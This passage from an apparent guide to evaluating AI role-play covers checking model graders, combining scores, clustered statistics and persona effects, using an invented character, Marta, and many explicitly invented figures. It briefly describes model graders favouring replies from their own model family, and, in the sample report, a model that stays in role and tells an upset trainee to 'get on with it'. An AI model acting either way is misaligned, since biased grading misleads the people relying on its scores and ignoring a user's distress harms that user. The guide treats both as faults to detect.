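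These were descriptions. Omissions are harder to judge in conversation because most of a persona's facts are irrelevant at any given moment. To plant an omission for Marta, the tester needs a remark that calls for the missing fact. When the colleague says "Bring your husband!", for instance, the original reply could mention that Ray is dead and the altered reply could ignore the remark.

Each altered reply should differ from its original in only one respect. One could get a fact wrong by having Marta offer to email a form, another could get her style wrong by having her tell a passenger "I really appreciate your patience", and a third could get her reaction wrong by having her agree to the manager's terms after one apology. Subtle errors are more informative than absurd ones, because almost any grader will notice if Marta claims to be a dentist.

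### Order and self-preference

A grader that compares two replies may favour one because of its position. The remedy is to make every comparison twice, with the order swapped. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70 of 100 comparisons when X's reply comes first, but in only 40 when it comes second. If the grader chose X both times in 40 pairs, Y both times in 30 and whichever came first in the other 30, the fair result for X is 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties. X may still be better, but the evidence is much weaker than the original 70 to 30.

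Order can also matter when a grader scores a batch of replies in one prompt, since a decent reply may look poor after an excellent one. Scoring each reply in a separate prompt avoids this.

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to favour replies from its own model or model family. It is harder to detect because the reply may deserve its high score. In *EvolvingWorld*, for example, another Claude model gave Claude Opus 4.6 a much higher style score than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This could be self-preference, or the Claude grader could give every model higher scores.

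The way to separate these explanations is to have two graders score models from both families. These scores out of five are invented:

| Grader | Model X's replies | Model Y's replies |
|---|---|---|
| From X's family | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| From Y's family | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The grader from X's family scores X 0.5 points higher than the second grader does, and Y 0.1 points higher. General leniency could explain 0.1 of X's increase, but not the other 0.4, which might come from self-preference by the first grader or from the second grader missing something good about X's replies. Human scores for a sample of both models' replies can show which explanation is right. If people rate the models equally, as the second grader does, the first grader is overrating X relative to Y.

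A grader that ranks its own model low may still favour it. In the CoSER results that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report, GPT-4o gave itself the lowest average of four large models, 54.8, compared with 59.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is mildly reassuring, but another grader might have scored GPT-4o even lower.

### Checking a grader for Marta

A tester can combine these checks in one procedure:

1. *Collect blind human scores.* At least two suitable raters score about 100 replies for facts, style and reactions, without seeing the grader's scores. The sample should include plenty of bad replies.
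2. *Compare individual scores.* For each component, the grader should agree with the raters about as well as they agree with one another. The tester should check separately whether it finds the replies that people fail.
3. *Plant errors.* About 25 for each component will reveal a serious blind spot. The tester should record whether the right score falls and whether the others stay put.
4. *Swap the order.* This applies to any pairwise choices.
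5. *Add a second grader from another family.* It should score the same replies with the same reference material.
6. *Check the ranking.* The models should come in the same order according to the human raters and both graders. If two models swap places, the tester should not treat one as better than the other.

The human raters have to answer the same question as the grader. Ratings of how much users enjoyed a reply would not fairly test an authenticity rubric, as PALATE's near-chance result for individual preferences shows.

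Here are invented results for a grader that has passed the order check:

| Check | Facts | Style | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two human raters | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Correlation between grader and human average | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Planted errors caught | 24 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

The grader is good enough to score Marta's facts and style. For reactions, its scores match people's scores far less closely than people's scores match each other, and it misses most of the planted errors. If the tester averaged the three components before checking, the good results for facts would partly hide the poor results for reactions.

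The tester then reads the 16 missed errors and finds that in 11 of them Marta politely gives in to an official too quickly. The rubric's criterion is whether her reaction is "reasonable", and the grader has been rewarding cooperation. The tester replaces "reasonable" with the range of acceptable reactions and adds that Marta reads terms at home before she signs anything.

The next check needs new replies and new planted errors, because the tester has just written the rubric to catch the old ones. If the grader now catches 22 of 25 and its correlation with people's scores rises to 0.65, it can score reactions too. If it still misses most of them, people should score Marta's reactions while the grader handles the rest. The tester should also repeat a small version of the check whenever the grader's model changes, and before using the rubric for a different character. A grader set up to treat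 refusing a form as right for Marta may misjudge a character who would sign any form he was given.

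## Combining the scores and reporting the result

Once graders have scored facts, style and reactions, people usually want a single number. The three common ways to calculate it can rank the same two models differently.

Suppose models A and B each give several hundred performances, and every performance passes or fails on each component. A pass might mean at least 4 out of 5. These figures are invented:

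| Model | Facts | Style | Reactions | Average | Minimum | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 45% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 42% |

The last column is calculated by treating passes on the three components as independent, so A's share is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.36 and B's is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Models A and B have the same *average*, although A gets the character's reactions wrong more than half the time. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. That suits a game studio comparing weekly versions of a character, since players may forgive an odd reaction if the voice is wonderful. The result also depends on the weights. If reactions count double, A's average falls to 67.5% and B's stays at 75%.

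The *minimum* is the pass rate of the weakest component. It suits a medical school that can't use a simulated patient unless facts, manner and reactions are all good enough. But one badly measured component can decide the result, as *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Chance also tends to lower the minimum. If a model's true pass rate is 75% on all three components and each estimate has a standard error of 6 points, the lowest of the three estimates will average about 70%.

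The *share that passes all three* is the easiest to interpret, because it is how often a trainee will meet a Marta who is convincing throughout. It suits any use where each conversation has to work on its own. But the tester has to count it from the performances. Multiplying the pass rates gives the correct share only if passes are independent, and they often aren't. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed more scenarios in all four media than multiplication would predict. With the pass rates in the table, A's true share could be from 25% to 45%, and B's from 25% to 75%. A reader who has only the three separate rates therefore can't tell which model is convincing throughout more often.

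Some faults are serious enough to override every other score. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests models that give visual guidance, a reply that fails on factual grounding loses overall credit even if it is relevant and concise. A tester could similarly fail any performance in which Marta sincerely says that Ray is alive, but deduct only a few points for a wrong shift time.

In practice, the choice of rule often matters less than this example suggests. *ATLAS* (2026) combined three scores for 26 models in four ways. The rankings from the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means correlated with one another at 0.995 or more, and the ranking from the minimum correlated with the one from the harmonic mean at 0.945 or more. However, that benchmark measures how models handle long texts, and the rule matters most when models have opposite strengths, as A and B do. *From Structure to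 Validity* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from more elaborate weights once the individual criteria had been judged. Improving the reactions rubric is therefore probably a better use of time than refining the formula. The tester should still choose the rule before seeing the results and publish the three component scores beside the total.

### Why 200 replies are not 200 tests

Suppose a model plays 20 personas, gives ten replies as each, and passes 150 of the 200. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval would be

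75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 75% ± 6 points

But a model that understands Marta will probably do well in most of her ten replies, and one that misreads her will repeat the mistake. The *within-persona correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two replies by the same persona are no more alike than replies by different personas, and 1 if each persona's replies all pass or all fail. With m replies per persona, the *design effect* is

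1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 replies contain about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √3.7, to about 12 points either side, or 63% to 87%.

Collecting more replies from the same personas hardly narrows the interval. With 20 personas and 100 replies each (2,000 in total), it still extends more than 10 points either side of the score, compared with 6 points for 200 personas and one reply each.

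The size of the correction varies, so testers need to measure it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without the correction on tests that ask several questions about each passage. The corrected standard error was three times as large for one reading test and 10% larger for another. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026), panels of 500 simulated survey respondents contained only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, because each persona consisted of four demographic attributes. Intervals that allowed for this repetition were typically 2.27 times as wide.

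### Resampling by persona

A tester can get the interval without estimating ρ by using a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw 20 personas at random from the 20 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Marta may come up twice and another persona not at all.
2. Take all ten replies of every persona drawn, and calculate the pass rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Drop the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

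Drawing single replies instead of whole personas would repeat the original mistake. *Beyond Detection* (2026) draws whole families of scenarios from a set of 20, and uses the same draws for every model so that the models are compared on matched tests.

Twenty personas are few even for this method. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors of this kind, and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests with known true pass rates. They found that the usual intervals were too narrow and that the correction for grouped questions did not fully fix them. They recommend Bayesian intervals for grouped data and the Wilson interval for independent passes and fails. So the 12 points in the example may be slightly optimistic.

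Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If two models play the same personas, the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's for each persona and calculate an interval for the average difference. If each model's pass rate has an interval of ±12 points and their scores correlate at 0.5 across personas, the interval for the difference is also about ±12 points, compared with ±17 if the tester treats the scores as independent. With ten models there are 45 pairs to compare, so about two will look different at the 5% level even if all ten models are equally good. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for these multiple comparisons and also calculates grouped standard errors.

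### Running the same test again

A model may refuse to sign the manager's form in one run and sign it in the next. Repeat runs reduce this randomness, but they can't make up for having too few situations. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies widely, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

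A thorough design can be expensive. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had each model answer 30 questions as each of 100 personas, ten times over, which took 30,000 requests per model. It estimated uncertainty by resampling the personas. Most testers would spend their money better by testing more situations with three to five runs each.

Marta should run the model at the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, that the finished product will use. Miller advises against lowering it to make the runs agree, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall score less precise.

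### What belongs beside the authenticity score

An authenticity score doesn't measure whether a performance is useful, safe or enjoyable. These qualities need separate scores, because improving one can worsen another.

*Task reliability* is whether the role-play serves its purpose. If Marta hangs up on a trainee manager after one sentence, her reaction may fit her character perfectly, but the trainee hasn't practised explaining the terms. Similarly, a simulated customer may have to give an order number or answer in a format that other software can read.

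*Safety* includes leaving the role when a user is in real distress and refusing dangerous requests made in character. It should be reported as a count of failures, with a description of each, because an average can make a rare but serious failure look like a small deduction. Even after 200 independent conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

*User satisfaction* has to come from users. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* keeps user experience separate from general quality and describes its combined score as "display-only".

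The report should also include a baseline without the persona, since a character may behave correctly only because the model would have done so anyway. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's choice with the model's default, which was what it chose when given only the character's name, location and factual memories. The default was already acceptable for the persona on about three choices in four. On fewer than one in five, the full persona demonstrably made the character act more or less forcefully in a way that suited them. Yet the same characters averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 in interviews about their knowledge, relationships and traits, and a character's interview score did not predict how much the persona affected their choices.

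### What a persona gains and costs in task work

Giving a model a role can also change how well it does other work. Ji, Lee and colleagues tested this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), using real chats in which a user had given the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and then a task. They wrote each request with and without the role, keeping the same task and the same one to three constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five rounds.

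Eight models each produced about 2,680 conversations across the two versions. A program checked the constraints. Qwen3.5-397B graded the other qualities with a checklist written for each task, and the researchers converted the results to a five-point scale. *Expert depth* measures whether the reply goes beyond generic advice, for example by weighing trade-offs. *Procedure* measures whether the reply delivers something complete and usable.

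| Model | Constraints met, no persona | Constraints met, persona | Change in expert depth | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
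| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |

All eight models got worse at following constraints, by 17 to 30 points. In one case, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it noted that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed, but used four commas in the surrounding explanation.

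The gains are less uniform. Ji and colleagues report that seven of the eight models, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved in both depth and procedure. But Llama's gain in depth could be due to chance (p = 0.114), which leaves six clear gains in depth.

Some of the improvement also comes from longer answers. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length from the Qwen models, the gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 and the gain in procedure from 0.69 to 0.23. Replies with a persona tended to contain slightly more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for length. They also followed constraints less well, and length hardly affected this difference.

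The gain in procedure held up best when other models regraded 200 pairs of Qwen3.5-397B's replies. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 across four graders, while the gain in depth ranged from 0.05 (graded by Claude Opus 4.8) to 0.37.

The loss on constraints doesn't depend on a model grader, so it is the firmest result, but the scores with a persona are oddly close. A very small Qwen model and GPT-5.4 were within six points of each other, and all eight models scored between 52% and 60%. If roles simply distracted the models, the stronger ones should have done better. Some requests may have combined a role with constraints that clashed with it, so that every model failed them. Checking whether the models all failed the same requests would help to settle this.

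The roles in the study were mostly jobs paired with a related task, so the gains in expertise may not carry over to Marta. The loss is more relevant to her, so a developer who needs her replies to stay under 40 words or follow a fixed format should test that requirement with and without her profile.

### A sample report on Marta

Every detail and figure in this report is invented. The test has only one persona, so its intervals come from resampling situations instead of personas.

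The purpose of this evaluation is to decide whether Model X can play Marta for depot managers who are learning to give bad news. The standard is fidelity for facts and style, and realism for reactions.

In the test, Model X (version of 1 December 2026) played Marta in 20 situations, ten times each, with the prompt, temperature and reminders that the product uses. A simulated manager spoke to her for up to 15 rounds and did not see the private parts of her profile.

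A score of at least 4 out of 5 is a pass. A model grader scored facts and style after its scores had matched blind human scores and it had caught planted errors. Two bus drivers scored reactions without seeing each other's scores. They agreed on 172 of the 200 verdicts, and a third driver decided the other 28.

| Result | Passes out of 200 | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 184 | 92% | 84–98% |
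| Style | 158 | 79% | 68–89% |
| Reactions | 124 | 62% | 49–75% |
| All three | 104 | 52% | 39–65% |

*Main fault.* In 41 of the 76 failed reactions, Marta gave in as soon as the manager apologised.

*Baseline.* With only Marta's name, age and job, the model passed 38% of reactions.

*Task reliability.* Six conversations broke down for technical reasons and count as failures above. In another 23, Marta hung up before the manager had explained the terms, which was in character but cut the exercise short.

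*Safety.* In 50 extra conversations, the trainee became upset and asked to stop. The model left the role in 49. In the other, it stayed in role as Marta and told the trainee to "get on with it".

*User satisfaction.* Twelve trainees gave the exercise an average of 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness. Two of them gave it a 2 because they found Marta too hostile.

We recommend Model X for practice with a trainer in the room, once the safety failure has been fixed. It is not suitable for assessing managers, because only about half of its performances are convincing throughout. These results apply only to the Marta character.

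### A checklist for someone else's score

| Check | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The report names its standard: fidelity, realism or appeal | Users enjoyed a character who was nothing like the profile |
| Facts, style and reactions have separate scores | Correct biography makes up for unbelievable reactions |
| The report gives the pass mark and the rule for combining scores | The authors picked the rule that favoured their model |
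| The cast includes unfamiliar and unpleasant characters | The model remembers famous characters, or can only play nice ones |
| The model wrote the character's earlier lines itself | It copied a voice that someone else had established |
| The same questions come early and late in long conversations | The character fades into an assistant |
| The score counts relevant facts shown as well as contradictions | The character avoids mistakes by saying almost nothing |
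| Genuine speech or behaviour went through the same scoring | The rubric rewards caricature |
| There is a baseline without the persona | The model's default behaviour passes for role-play |
| Graders match blind human scores on each component and catch planted errors | The grader misses one kind of fault |
| The report gives the number of personas and situations, and resamples by them | The interval is too narrow because similar replies count as independent |
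| There are repeat runs, and breakdowns count as failures | One lucky run, or missing failures, raised the score |
| Task reliability, safety and satisfaction appear separately | A convincing character is useless, unsafe or unpleasant to talk to |
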